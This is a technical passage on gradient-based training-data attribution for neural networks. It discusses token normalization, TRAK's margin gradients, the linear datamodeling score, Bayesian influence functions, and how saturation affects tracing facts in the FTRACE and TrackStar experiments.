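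Another experiment, with Chinese web text, showed how a few tokens can dominate a comparison. The queries were excerpts from training texts. When an excerpt began at the start of its text, the older methods did about as well as token normalization, because the largest gradients were mostly at the beginning and so appeared in both the excerpt and the full text. When the excerpt began later, accuracy fell for every method except token normalization.

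Liu and Yang justify normalizing gradients by arguing that influence estimates have larger errors for longer gradients, and they show that errors grow in proportion to gradient length in a small classifier. But errors would also grow this way if the relative error were the same for every example, so this result doesn't show that estimates from short gradients are more accurate for their size. For isolated examples, those estimates can be far too small.

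By contrast, one result suggests that keeping confident tokens' gradients small can help. TRAK uses the gradient of the margin, which equals the loss gradient divided by $-(1-p)$, so it doesn't shrink as the model becomes confident. TRAK then multiplies by $1-p$ to convert the result back to loss. When Chang and colleagues applied this factor to each token separately, the mean reciprocal rank on the Wikipedia sentences was 0.122. When they applied an average factor to the whole sentence, so that confident tokens entered the sum at full size, it fell to 0.001.

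The two experiments differ in several ways. A margin gradient still varies in length with the network's sensitivity, and Chang and colleagues did not use unit normalization in that comparison. The task may also matter. A phone number in a biography is unique, so restoring every token helps to identify the text. Among 20 million sentences, the restored tokens are mostly common words and predictable word endings, which match many irrelevant sentences. Token normalization is probably most useful for tracing distinctive strings, and using it on a general corpus calls for caution.

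Normalizing at the token level also makes rounding errors matter more. If the loss were computed in bf16, rounding would make the gradients of all 99 confident tokens wrong. These gradients would make up a negligible part of the text's ordinary gradient but nearly all of its token-normalized gradient.

### What a normalized direction measures

Normalized gradients differ only in direction, so comparing them requires knowing what direction represents. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) separated two possibilities that usually occur together, the skill a question tests and the format of its answer. They rewrote five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading, arithmetic, science and code, in seven answer formats: two yes-or-no judgments, four multiple-choice formats with different labels, and JSON, a structured data format. They then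 compared the gradients of 64 examples from each of the 35 combinations.

The average cosine between gradients was near 0.4 for different benchmarks with the same type of answer, and near 0.0 for the same benchmark with different types of answer. The gradient for an arithmetic question in multiple-choice form was more similar to the gradient for a multiple-choice trivia question than to the gradient for the same arithmetic question in yes-or-no form. The pattern held in models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and at every stage of training tested. Shared vocabulary can't fully explain it, because Kim and colleagues left out the layers that store token embeddings and compute the logits.

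The 0.4 figure is corrected for variation within each dataset, so individual pairs of examples are less similar than that on average. If examples within each dataset had an average cosine of 0.25, the uncorrected average cosine between the two datasets would be 0.1.

This affects LESS, a widely used 2024 method for choosing fine-tuning data. LESS ranks examples by cosine similarity so that the length of an answer does not drive the score through the size of its gradient. Its developers described the signal as going beyond surface form to the reasoning skills a task needs. Kim and colleagues found that when the target was a multiple-choice benchmark, single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the data LESS selected as in the original pool. When the target was a reasoning benchmark, step-by-step answers were 2.4 times as common, or 1.7 times under a broader definition of such answers.

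Selecting for format can be useful, since practising the right format can raise a benchmark score. The cosine between two examples' gradients may correctly predict that a training step on one would lower the loss on the other, but this doesn't mean that the examples share any subject matter, or that the model learned from one what it uses to predict the other.

TrackStar partly addresses this problem. Its early results often imitated the wording of the question template, so Chang and colleagues mixed the query gradients into the curvature matrix:

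$$R = \lambda R_{\text{queries}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{training}}$$

Multiplying by $R^{-1/2}$ then shrinks the directions that all the queries share, such as those belonging to the template. With $\lambda$ chosen so that the shrinking affected roughly the 1,000 strongest directions, this raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.295 to 0.365.

This correction may work less well for confident examples. TrackStar calculates $R$ before unit normalization, so each gradient contributes in proportion to its squared length. A gradient with a residual of 0.8 therefore contributes 640,000 times as much as one with a residual of 0.001. If confident examples share a direction that uncertain examples lack, that direction will contribute little to $R$, and the correction will leave it in place or even amplify it.

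Kim and colleagues did not separate their examples by confidence, and format could matter either more or less for the confident ones. Suppose the correct answer is "B". If the remaining probability is on "A", "C" and "D", the model is predicting the right format, and the gradient concerns the choice between options. If it is on "The", the model still gives a little probability to answers that don't start with a letter option, and the gradient is largely about format. Both can happen when "B" has a probability of 0.999, and unit normalization would give both gradients full weight. Repeating the measurement with the examples sorted by probability would show which case is more common.

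## Measuring log-odds or sampled losses instead of the loss gradient

Unit normalization discards a gradient's whole length, including the part that reflects how sensitive the network is to the example. Differentiating the margin instead of the loss removes only the factor $1-p$ from the gradient.

### The gradient of the margin

The loss on a single prediction is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and its slope with respect to the margin $m$ is $-(1-p)$. The chain rule then gives

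$$\nabla_\theta L = -(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta m$$

For one prediction, the gradients of the loss and the margin point in exactly opposite directions, because raising the margin lowers the loss. Otherwise, they differ only in length. In the Paris example, the margin's gradient with respect to the three logits is (1, −0.73, −0.27). The length of this gradient is always between 1 and $\sqrt2$, however confident the model is.

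The margin gradient can still shrink if the logits become less sensitive to the parameters. Park and colleagues removed a tanh function, which flattens out for large inputs, from just before the last layer of a BERT language model. They report that removing it kept the outputs from levelling off and improved their attribution results. Switching from the loss to the margin would not have had the same effect, because the tanh affects both gradients.

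For a text with several tokens, the loss gradient and the summed margin gradient usually point in different directions:

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\sum_j (1-p_j)\,\nabla_\theta m_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_j \nabla_\theta m_j$$

In the earlier text, 99 tokens have a probability of 0.999 and one has a probability of 0.2. If their margin gradients are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between the loss gradient and the sum of the margin gradients is only 0.11, ignoring the sign. The surprising token dominates the loss gradient, while all 100 tokens count equally in the margin sum. The margin sum therefore has the same advantages and problems as token normalization, including a tendency to match common words.

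An analyst can avoid the change of direction by treating the whole text as one prediction with probability $P$, the product of its token probabilities. The gradient of $\log(P/(1-P))$ is the text's loss gradient divided by $-(1-P)$, so it has the same direction apart from the sign. But the confident tokens then still contribute almost nothing to that direction.

Dividing a computed loss gradient by $1-p$ is a poor way to get the margin gradient. After Softmax Collapse, the correct output's entry is zero and stays zero when divided by an accurate value of $1-p$. If the software also rounds $1-p$ to zero, the result is undefined. A safer method is to calculate the margin directly from the logits, leaving the correct output out of the log-sum-exp, and differentiate that. The margin's slope with respect to the correct logit is then exactly 1, and its other slopes come from a softmax over the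 wrong outputs alone. Multiplying this margin gradient by $-(1-p)$, computed as $-e^{-m}/(1+e^{-m})$, recovers the loss gradient accurately.

### How TRAK uses the margin

TRAK treats each margin as a linear function of the parameters near the trained model. This turns the network into a logistic regression whose inputs are margin gradients. With a single trained model, the calculation has four steps:

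1. Compute the margin gradient of every training example and of the query.
2. Multiply each gradient by the same random matrix, which compresses it to a few thousand numbers while roughly preserving dot products. Call the result $\phi$.
3. Add up $\phi_j\phi_j^\top$ over the training examples and invert the sum, which is the second-moment matrix. Multiplying by the inverse shrinks the directions in which many training examples have large gradients.
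4. Multiply each training example's score by its own $1-p_i$.

The score of training example $i$ for the query is then

$$\tau_i = \phi_q^\top\Big(\sum_j \phi_j\phi_j^\top\Big)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

A positive score means the example raises the query's margin. The full method repeats this calculation for several models trained on random subsets of the data. It averages $1-p_i$ separately from the rest of the formula, then multiplies the two averages. For tasks with more than two classes, it also sets small scores to zero.

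The margin removes the query's residual from the score but leaves the training example's residual in place:

| Query's probability | Training example's probability | Residual factor with loss gradients | Residual factor in TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9999 | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.9999 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 |

Removing the query's residual matters only in some cases. With one model and a one-token query, the residual multiplies every score by the same factor, so removing it doesn't change the ranking. Removing it does matter when an analyst adds up scores from several queries, uses a fixed threshold, or traces a query of several tokens. It also matters when the analyst averages over models or checkpoints, because the loss gradient gives more weight to those that predict the query badly.

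The training side keeps its factor because training minimises the loss, so changing an example's weight changes the gradient of the training objective in proportion to that example's loss gradient. An analyst can choose which output of the query to measure, but the training gradient has to match the loss the model was trained on.

### When a confident training example should score near zero

*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes how much an example contributed to a model from how sensitive the finished model is to it. It measures sensitivity by training the finished model a little further, with and without the example, and comparing the results. For a confidently predicted example, the two runs receive almost the same gradients at first, so a near-zero sensitivity score is correct.

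Their analysis also covers models that have not finished training. In that case, the factor for a training example becomes

$$(1-p_i)\,(1-p_i\,\Delta m_i),$$

where $\Delta m_i$ is the predicted change in the example's margin if training continues on all the data. If the margin is still rising, the factor is even smaller than $1-p_i$. Allowing for unfinished training therefore doesn't restore a confident example's score.

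As a measure of an example's contribution, a near-zero score can be right if the example has many similar neighbours, but it is wrong for an isolated memorised example. TRAK's factor of $1-p_i$ remains for the isolated example partly because the method leaves the curvature weights $p_j(1-p_j)$ out of its matrix. With no weight decay and no other example in the same direction, including these weights would put $1-p_i$ in the denominator and cancel the one in the numerator.

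Averaging $1-p_i$ over models trained on random halves of the data partly makes up for the missing weights. If a memorised example has a probability of 0.9999 in the models that trained on it and 0.01 in the others, the average of $1-p_i$ is about 0.495. In principle, the formula for deleting an example applies only to models that trained on it, but Park and colleagues found that including the other models gave slightly better results.

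Wei and colleagues found that single-model TRAK agreed poorly with further training averaged over 100 random orderings of the data. The plain dot product of loss gradients was among the methods that agreed best at first, but its agreement declined as training went on. The agreement of influence functions declined less over longer training but never matched the dot product's best results. Using the loss for the query gradient can't explain the dot product's advantage over TRAK, because for a single prediction it rescales every score by the same factor.

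### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS) to judge attribution methods by their predictions about retraining. They took 100 random halves of the training data and trained five models on each. For a given query, they averaged the five models' margins for each half, and summed the attribution scores of the training examples in that half to get the method's prediction. The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and actual margins across the 100 halves, averaged over 2,000 queries, with 1 meaning a perfect ranking.

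| Task | TRAK | TracIn | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2, cats and dogs | 0.203 | 0.056 | – |
| CIFAR-10, ten kinds of image | 0.271 | 0.056 | 0.037 |
| QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question | 0.416 | 0.077 | 0.114 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 kinds of image | 0.188 | 0.008 | 0.037 |

On CIFAR-10, TRAK took about 20 minutes, including training 20 models, compared with an estimated 20,000 minutes for influence functions. A version of TracIn that used cosine similarity scored about the same as ordinary TracIn, although unit normalization had made a large difference in the fact-tracing tests.

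The margin probably accounts for little of TRAK's lead. Park and colleagues removed or changed one part of the method at a time on CIFAR-2:

| Version of TRAK | LDS |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.499 |
| Without the factor $1-p_i$ | 0.391 |
| With the curvature weights in the matrix | 0.403 |
| With $1-p_i$ averaged together with the rest of the formula | 0.416 |
| Without the inverse matrix | 0.056 |

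Without the inverse matrix, TRAK scored the same as TracIn, even though it still used margin gradients. The comparison is also uneven for influence functions, whose gradients came only from the last layer. When Park and colleagues limited TRAK to the last layer on QNLI, its score fell from 0.589 to 0.195, close to the 0.19 they reported there for influence functions. TRAK's score also rose with the number of models, on CIFAR-2 from 0.096 with one model to 0.203 with five and 0.516 with 100.

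Removing $1-p_i$ lowered the score by about a fifth, which is good evidence that less confident training examples tend to matter more. However, the test averaged this factor over models, many of which had not trained on the example, so it doesn't show that $1-p_i$ from a single finished model is equally useful. Restoring the curvature weights also lowered the score, although they are part of the theory and would help with isolated examples. This may be because the weighted matrix is almost zero in directions that only confident examples cover, so its inverse magnifies noise there.

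Park and colleagues chose to predict the margin rather than the loss because earlier theory and experiments suggested that margins depend almost linearly on which examples are in the training set, while the loss is much less linear. They did not test the two against each other. The LDS would be a weak test of this choice because the loss falls whenever the margin rises. With a single model per subset, the two rank the subsets in exactly opposite order, and averaging over five models allows only small differences.

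Another of their experiments suggests that gradients remain informative as training proceeds. With 100 models, TRAK's score on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.100 after one pass through the data to 0.204 after five and 0.308 after 25. The score would eventually fall if margin gradients lost their information as models became confident, but it showed no sign of falling within 25 passes.

The highest scores are still far from 1. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) reached at most about 0.21 with TRAK on ImageNet. They attribute the low figure to the limits of current methods and to randomness in retraining, which no attribution score can predict. Scores computed from models 1,000 times smaller predicted the large model's behavior almost as well, at 0.19. Small models usually fit their training data less closely, so using one might also reduce the number of near-zero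 residuals, but this needs testing.

Testing high-scoring examples directly gave stronger evidence. Park and colleagues trained a model to match images with captions, removed the 400 training pairs that TRAK ranked highest for a given image and caption, and retrained. This lowered the similarity the model assigned to the pair by 0.36 on average. Removing the 400 nearest neighbours lowered it by 0.11, and removing the pairs that TracIn ranked highest had no significant effect. These results support TRAK's highest scores but don't show whether its near-zero scores are right.

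### Sampling nearby models

In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) replace gradients at the trained parameters with losses measured at many nearby parameter settings. They sample these settings, favouring those that fit the training data well, and record the loss on each training example and query. If a training example's loss and the query's loss tend to rise and fall together, giving the example more weight in training should lower the query's loss.

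The local Bayesian influence function is minus the covariance of the two losses:

$$\text{BIF}(z,z_q) = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(L(z;\theta),\,L(z_q;\theta)\big)$$

The sampled parameters follow a distribution proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i L(z_i;\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2\Big),$$

where $\theta^s$ stands for the trained parameters and $\gamma$ controls how close the samples stay to them. The covariance comes from asking how the query's average loss changes when $z$ gains weight. Increasing that weight makes parameters with a high loss on $z$ less likely. The derivative of the average is then exactly the negative covariance.

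If the samples stay close together and the loss surface is roughly bowl-shaped, the covariance is the damped influence function plus smaller terms. Some of these terms depend on the curvature of each example's loss, so the covariance can be nonzero even when an example's gradient is zero. For example, a squared-error loss of $w^2$ has zero gradient at $w=0$, but the loss still varies as $w$ moves around 0.

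Cross-entropy benefits less from the extra terms, because the curvature of a confident example's loss also contains the factor $1-p$, as do all the higher derivatives with respect to the margin. The samples have to reach parameters at which the model is no longer confident. Suppose the training example and the query are identical, with a probability of 0.9999 and thus a margin of 9.21, and sampling varies that margin with a bell-shaped distribution:

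| Standard deviation of the margin | Size of the covariance predicted from gradients | Actual size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00000001 | 0.00000005 |
| 3 | 0.00000009 | 0.003 |

With the wider spread, the actual covariance is about 30,000 times larger than predicted. Most of it comes from rare samples. Only about one in 900 makes the margin negative, so an estimate from a few hundred samples would be unreliable.

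Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives a correlation, which removes the residual factors much as unit normalization does. Kreer and colleagues use this correlation for their illustrations. In the language model Pythia-2.8B, it linked "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three". The correlation shows that two losses move together but not how large the effect is. It also requires accurate losses, since a loss that rounds to zero in every sample has no variation to measure.

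### Retraining tests and costs of the Bayesian method

Kreer and colleagues tested the Bayesian method on CIFAR-10 by retraining a small image network on random subsets. They compared it with EK-FAC, which approximates the influence function's inverse Hessian one layer at a time. The two were about equally accurate. The Bayesian method did slightly better on small training sets and slightly worse on large ones, though the difference on large sets was within the margin of error. Both beat TRAK, but TRAK was run with only one model. The scores varied a lot between repetitions of the whole experiment.

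Their LDS formula also differs from that of Park and colleagues. For each retrained model, it correlates predicted with actual losses across queries, so a method gets credit for predicting which test images are hard. The query's residual affects this version because it changes the relative size of scores for different queries. Results from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

The experiments did not separate training examples with near-zero loss from the rest, and the image networks probably had few of them. Kreer and colleagues trained those networks with label smoothing of 0.2, which spreads part of the target probability over all ten classes. This makes the target for the correct class about 0.82, so training penalizes higher probabilities.

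The sampling also stayed close to the trained model. Its $\gamma$ of 10,000 limits each parameter to a standard deviation of about 0.01. For a margin to vary with a standard deviation of 3, as in the second row of the table, its gradient would need a length of about 300. It is still unknown whether the method can detect the influence of a memorised, confident example in practice.

The Bayesian method did worse on a language model. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on random halves of a set of Wikipedia passages. The method had an LDS of 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for the dot product of gradients. They had already searched widely for good sampling settings, and they attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling from language models.

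The Bayesian method runs the model on every training example and query of interest once per sample, so its running time depends on how many of them the analyst wants to study. In the CIFAR-10 test, which used 400 samples, EK-FAC was about five times faster. In the Pythia-2.8B test, which used 2,000 samples with 400 training passages and 18 queries, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster, because EK-FAC first has to fit its approximation of the Hessian. The Bayesian method would lose this advantage in a search through a whole pretraining corpus, since 2,000 samples would mean running the model over the corpus 2,000 times.

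The Bayesian method can also use the same samples to score every training token against every query token. An analyst could then examine confidently predicted tokens separately, so that surprising tokens in the same passage don't mask their scores.

### Margins that grow without changing the prediction

A margin can keep growing after further growth has almost no effect on the probability. Suppose removing a document lowers two queries' margins by 3, one from 12 to 9 and the other from 1 to −2. The first query's probability falls from 0.999994 to 0.99988, which almost nobody would notice, while the second's falls from 0.73 to 0.12. The small loss gradient on the first query is useful in this respect because it gives that query's change little weight.

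The LDS has the same weakness as the margin. If 100 retrained models all predict a query correctly with margins between 9 and 12, the score still depends on how well a method ranks the models by margin. A high score on such queries would show that the method can predict small differences in certainty, but not that it can find the training examples that made the predictions correct.

Some of the growth may also have little to do with the query. Multiplying all the logits by 1.01 raises a margin of 10 by at least 0.1, and the effect is larger for more confident predictions. Prieto and colleagues found that small networks increasingly scale up their logits this way after learning their training data. A training example that encouraged such scaling would appear to support every confident prediction, even on unrelated subjects. TRAK's inverse matrix should reduce this effect if many training examples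 share the scaling direction.

An analyst who suspects this could measure the difference between the correct logit and that of one plausible wrong answer, such as "Paris" minus "Lyon". Scaling up all the logits still increases this difference, but changes that affect only implausible tokens don't. The comparison also makes the question more specific, because a document that helps the model distinguish Paris from Lyon is more relevant than one that only helps it rule out "a".

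For judging practical importance, the predicted margin change $\Delta m$ can be converted back into a probability:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(m+\Delta m)}}$$

If the margin is 12, removing a set of documents has to lower it by 12 to bring the probability down to 0.5. Adding up the documents' individual scores gives a rough idea of which sets might do this, but a change that large is well beyond the range where the linear approximation is reliable, so confirming it requires retraining.

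## Tracing facts the model already knew to their training data

Tracing a fact means finding the training examples the model learned it from. Developers usually pretrain a language model on a huge general corpus and then fine-tune it on a smaller dataset. An analyst may have only the data and a few checkpoints from fine-tuning, even when the model learned the fact in pretraining.

### Saturated queries and saturated training examples

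A query is saturated if the model already answers it confidently at the start of the analysed period. A training example is saturated if the model already predicts its text. Either kind of saturation brings influence-function and TracIn scores close to zero, because the residuals of both the query and the training example are factors in the score.

TracIn is limited in what it can find for a saturated query. If training takes small, plain gradient steps and the analyst scores every step, the scores of all the training examples add up to the total fall in the query's loss. Suppose pretraining raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.1 to 0.999, and fine-tuning raises it to 0.9999. The loss falls by 2.302 in pretraining and by 0.0009 in fine-tuning, so all the fine-tuning examples together account for about 0.04% of the total fall. Individual fine-tuning scores can be larger than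 their sum if positive and negative scores cancel.

Such a low score is correct for the fine-tuning period, because a document that repeats a fact the model already knew did not teach the model that fact. The document may have stopped the model from forgetting the fact, but TracIn would detect that only if the query's loss rose for a while and the analyst had a checkpoint from that time.

Training examples can be saturated from the start of fine-tuning if they contain sentences from the pretraining corpus. Unit normalization scales their small gradients to the same length as all the others, but a high cosine similarity doesn't show that the model learned anything from these examples during fine-tuning.

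### The FTRACE benchmark

In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues built a benchmark called FTRACE and used it to run the first quantitative test of fact tracing. They used mT5-base, a model with 580 million parameters whose pretraining corpus includes all of Wikipedia.

The first of FTRACE's two datasets contains real facts. Its training examples, about 1.56 million in all, came from sentences in Wikipedia abstracts that were already labelled with the facts they state. Each example hid the subject or object of a fact, and the model was fine-tuned to fill the gap. The 31,479 queries were short template sentences, such as one about where the newsreader Mishal Husain works. Every training sentence labelled with the same fact as the query counted as a correct source. Queries had an average of 83 correct training examples, counting different gaps in the same sentence separately.

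The other dataset contains invented facts, which the model could not have seen before. They join 5,000 made-up entities at random through 37 relations such as "was born in". Each entity has four names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and each relation has two wordings, so a query often shares few words with its sources.

Scoring every training example would have cost too much, so they ranked a smaller set of candidates for each query:

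- all the correct examples
- the top 100 results from BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight
- 100 random examples with the same answer as the query
- 100 other random examples

A small set has fewer wrong examples that could outrank the correct ones, so it can only raise TracIn's score. BM25's score is exact because the set contains all its top results. The effect of a small set can be large. When Chang and colleagues repeated the test with TRAK and 300 wrong candidates per query, TRAK's mean reciprocal rank was 0.401, compared with 0.001 in a search of all 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences in their dataset.

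To avoid saturated queries, Akyürek and colleagues kept only facts that the model learned in fine-tuning. The correct answer had to be outside the model's top three guesses beforehand and first afterwards. They also reported results for facts learned during pretraining. TracIn used three checkpoints from either pretraining or fine-tuning, with unit normalization and the best-performing layers. For comparison, another method matched texts by the model's hidden states, the internal values it computes while reading, without using gradients. The table gives mean reciprocal ranks on a scale from 0 to 100:

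| Method | Real facts learned in fine-tuning | Real facts learned in pretraining | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.6 | 77.6 | 87.7 |
| TracIn, fine-tuning checkpoints | 48.6 | 64.2 | 100 |
| TracIn, pretraining checkpoints | 62.4 | 54.5 | – |
| Hidden states, fine-tuned model | 64.3 | 51.2 | 99.6 |
| Any example with the same answer | 14.5 | 15.8 | 36.5 |

On real facts, a word search that knows nothing about the model beat every method that examines it. On invented facts, TracIn was perfect.

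### Whether saturation explains the results

Akyürek and colleagues concluded that saturation is an important factor. The results on the invented facts seem to support this, since TracIn overtook BM25 once the model could not have known the answers in advance. But the invented dataset also reduced word overlap and replaced varied Wikipedia prose with short, regular sentences. Matching by hidden states improved from 64.3 to 99.6, although that method has no loss gradient to saturate, and BM25 improved too. Much of TracIn's improvement may therefore have come from the invented task being easier.

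The choice of queries also makes saturation a weaker explanation. If three other answers were more probable than the correct one, the correct answer's probability was at most 0.25. Such a query still has substantial loss when fine-tuning begins, yet TracIn scored only 48.6 with fine-tuning checkpoints. Saturated training examples may partly explain this score, because the model had already been trained on Wikipedia. But their small gradients could not have lowered the ranking directly, since TracIn normalized them.

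Saturation is even less able to explain the differences between checkpoints. For facts learned in fine-tuning, pretraining checkpoints gave better results, although the model did not yet know the answers. For facts learned in pretraining, fine-tuning checkpoints did better, by 64.2 to 54.5, although saturation should have left less signal in their gradients. Akyürek and colleagues warn against comparing the two groups of facts, because facts learned in pretraining had about 2.5 times as many correct examples. That difference cannot explain the gap between checkpoints within one group, because the queries and candidates are the same.

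The three fine-tuning checkpoints scored 49.1, 47.3 and 48.7 when used separately, with no clear decline over training. A normalized score can apparently find sentences about a fact whether or not the model was learning it at the time, which makes the benchmark a poor test of saturation.

A better test would keep the text the same and change only when the model learned the facts. A researcher could invent 1,000 facts, teach the model a random half of them, then fine-tune it on documents stating all 1,000. If saturation is the cause, tracing to the fine-tuning documents should fail mainly for the half the model already knew. None of the studies discussed here ran this experiment.

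### Removing the sentences that state a fact

FTRACE counts a sentence as correct if it states the fact, but the model may not depend on that sentence to predict the fact. Park and colleagues tested this by removing sentences and fine-tuning mT5-small (300 million parameters) again. On FTRACE, TRAK scored 42 out of 100, compared with 9 for TracIn and 77 for BM25.

They chose 50 facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. For each fact they listed the 500 training examples that TRAK ranked highest, and removed all 50 lists at once. They did the same with BM25's lists, and separately removed every example labelled as stating one of the facts. The results are averages over eight models:

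| Examples removed | Number removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK's highest-ranked | 17,914 | 34% |
| BM25's highest-ranked | 18,146 | 10% |
| All examples labelled as stating the facts | 10,780 | 12% |

The models still answered 88% of the queries correctly without any labelled source for these facts. TRAK's examples had about three times as much effect, although fewer of its top results stated the fact. This is strong evidence that a method can score low on FTRACE and still find influential examples.

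Park and colleagues suggest several reasons. The labels could be incomplete. A model could combine facts, for instance that the largest pyramid is in Giza and Giza is in Egypt. Or it could learn a pattern, such as that people from Bulgaria are Bulgarian, and apply it to Korea.

Another plausible reason is that the model already partly knew some of the facts before fine-tuning. An answer it ranked second could already have had a probability of almost 0.5. Fine-tuning may then have taught the model how to answer this kind of question, using a fact it had learned from Wikipedia in pretraining. If so, even restricting the analysis to facts "learned" in fine-tuning does not exclude facts the model partly knew. A researcher could test this by recording each correct answer's probability before fine-tuning and comparing the effect of removal on facts with high and low probabilities.

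### Tracing facts through a whole pretraining corpus

TrackStar avoids part of the problem by searching the pretraining data itself. Chang and colleagues used it to trace 5,415 facts, first in the Wikipedia sentences and then in C4, the web corpus on which they had trained their 8-billion-parameter model. They compared it with BM25 and with Gecko, a neural search model that matches texts by meaning. The table shows how well each method found text stating the fact, and how much one further training step on a top-ten result raised the probability of the correct answer:

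| Method | Wikipedia: mean reciprocal rank | Wikipedia: rise in probability | C4: mean reciprocal rank | C4: rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41% | 0.687 | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.31% | 0.636 | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90% | 0.338 | 2.11% |

Training on Wikipedia sentences labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52%, also less than training on TrackStar's choices did. Park and colleagues found in fine-tuning that the text that states a fact is often not the text that most changes the prediction, and this therefore seems to hold for pretrained models too.

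Many of TrackStar's results support an answer indirectly. For the answer that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, the top passage repeated that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. For the claim that the runner Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the results were about other people named Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from the name.

Chang and colleagues suggest that saturation affects very common facts. When between 100 and 1,000 passages in C4 mentioned both parts of a fact, close to 40% of TrackStar's top results stated it. The share dropped for facts with more than 10,000 such passages. For example, the top result for the fact that the Munich Symphony Orchestra is from Germany was a passage about a recording by an Amsterdam orchestra. The model probably learned early that Munich is in Germany, so the relevant gradients may have been tiny by the end of training.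 But the model may also have learned this from thousands of passages, each of which had little influence. Some of the most common "facts" were also badly formed, such as one about which country "City" is in.

A comparison of facts the model got right and wrong gives more direct evidence. In both cases, the methods searched for Wikipedia sentences supporting the correct answer:

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank, model right | Mean reciprocal rank, model wrong |
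|---|---|---|
| Dot product of gradients | 0.055 | 0.086 |
| Cosine of gradients | 0.258 | 0.286 |
| TrackStar | 0.358 | 0.379 |
| Gecko | 0.611 | 0.641 |

The dot product did 36% worse on facts the model knew, as expected from saturation. But the length of the query's gradient cannot change how training sentences are ranked, so it is more likely that sentences stating known facts had short gradients and were outranked by outliers. The gap was only about 6% for TrackStar. It was nearly as large for Gecko, at 5%, and Gecko does not use the model's gradients, so the known facts may just have been slightly harder to search for. After normalization, there is little difference left that saturation could explain.

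TrackStar's scores also rose during pretraining and with model size. If facts became untraceable once a model knew them, the scores should have been lowest for well-trained models.

The test of one further training step also saturates. A fact with a probability of 0.999 can gain at most 0.1 percentage points, so the test gives very little information about any passage when the model already knows the fact well. With Wikipedia sentences chosen by TrackStar, the average rise in probability was 0.69% for facts the model got right and 1.42% for the rest. With sentences chosen by BM25, the rises were 0.30% and 0.66%.

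### More recent tests on language models

Tests on fine-tuned models are less encouraging for gradient methods. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on tasks with several categories of example. They checked whether the highest-scoring training example came from the same category as the query. For Llama 2 on a task with five emotions, two versions of the influence function and the plain dot product were right 27–33% of the time, while matching hidden states was right 88.5% of the time. On arithmetic problems, all four methods were right at least 98% of the time.

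Li and colleagues also measured accuracy at successive checkpoints. As fine-tuning converged, the gradient methods were inaccurate and unstable, while matching hidden states still worked well. Saturation would produce this pattern, since hidden states do not shrink when the loss does. Li and colleagues instead suggest that gradient directions become erratic near the end of training. They did not sort the examples by loss, which could have helped distinguish the two explanations.

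Belonging to the same category is also only a rough sign of influence, so as a check, new models were fine-tuned on the examples each method selected. For emotions and a grammar task, the examples chosen by hidden states produced better models. So gradient scores do not seem to do poorly on those tasks entirely because of how the test defines a correct answer.

Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, found a sharper contrast at the final checkpoint of a 1.2-billion-parameter OLMo model. Given a paraphrase of one of 988 fine-tuning examples, they used the cosine of full gradients to pick the original from five similar candidates, and were right 99.3% of the time. When they paraphrased only the prompt and let the model write its own answer, accuracy fell to 21.8%, barely above the 20% expected by chance.

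Models are usually confident about the text they write, so saturation could have contributed. The few uncertain tokens in an answer would dominate its gradient, even after normalization. But the model's answer may also have had little in common with the answer in the training example. If so, that example was not necessarily its source. Using gradients from a small part of the network raised accuracy to about 36%, but the researchers chose that part for its accuracy on this task, so the gain might be smaller on new queries.

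Layer choice matters for saturation because a parameter can affect scores without having learned anything. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) give the example of a bias (a constant added to a layer's output) that stays at zero throughout training because the examples' gradients cancel. Its individual gradients still enter every score. They found that cancellation was worse in later layers and recommended using the word-embedding layer, the network's first. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) found that cancellation was an unreliable guide and got better results from attention layers in the middle. Both groups studied classification tasks, so it is not yet clear which layers keep the most information about a fact the model already knows.

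### Choosing checkpoints

The most direct remedy for saturation is to use checkpoints from before the model learned the fact. An analyst can find them by running the query through each saved checkpoint and recording the probability of the correct answer, which takes little compute because it needs no gradients. If the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.9 between two checkpoints, the examples used in training between them are the most important to examine. If it is already 0.99 at the first checkpoint, the model learned the fact earlier, and the saved checkpoints can't show how.

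Akyürek and colleagues spaced their checkpoints by training loss to place more of them where the model was learning quickly. Their pretraining checkpoints came from steps 5,100, 10,200 and 15,300 of 80,000, all in the first fifth of training. This is a sensible default, but training loss is an average over all the data. The loss on a single token often drops over a short interval, and the model may learn a rare fact long after the average has levelled off, so three checkpoints could easily miss the drop. Spacing checkpoints by the loss on the query itself would be better, provided the developer saved enough of them.

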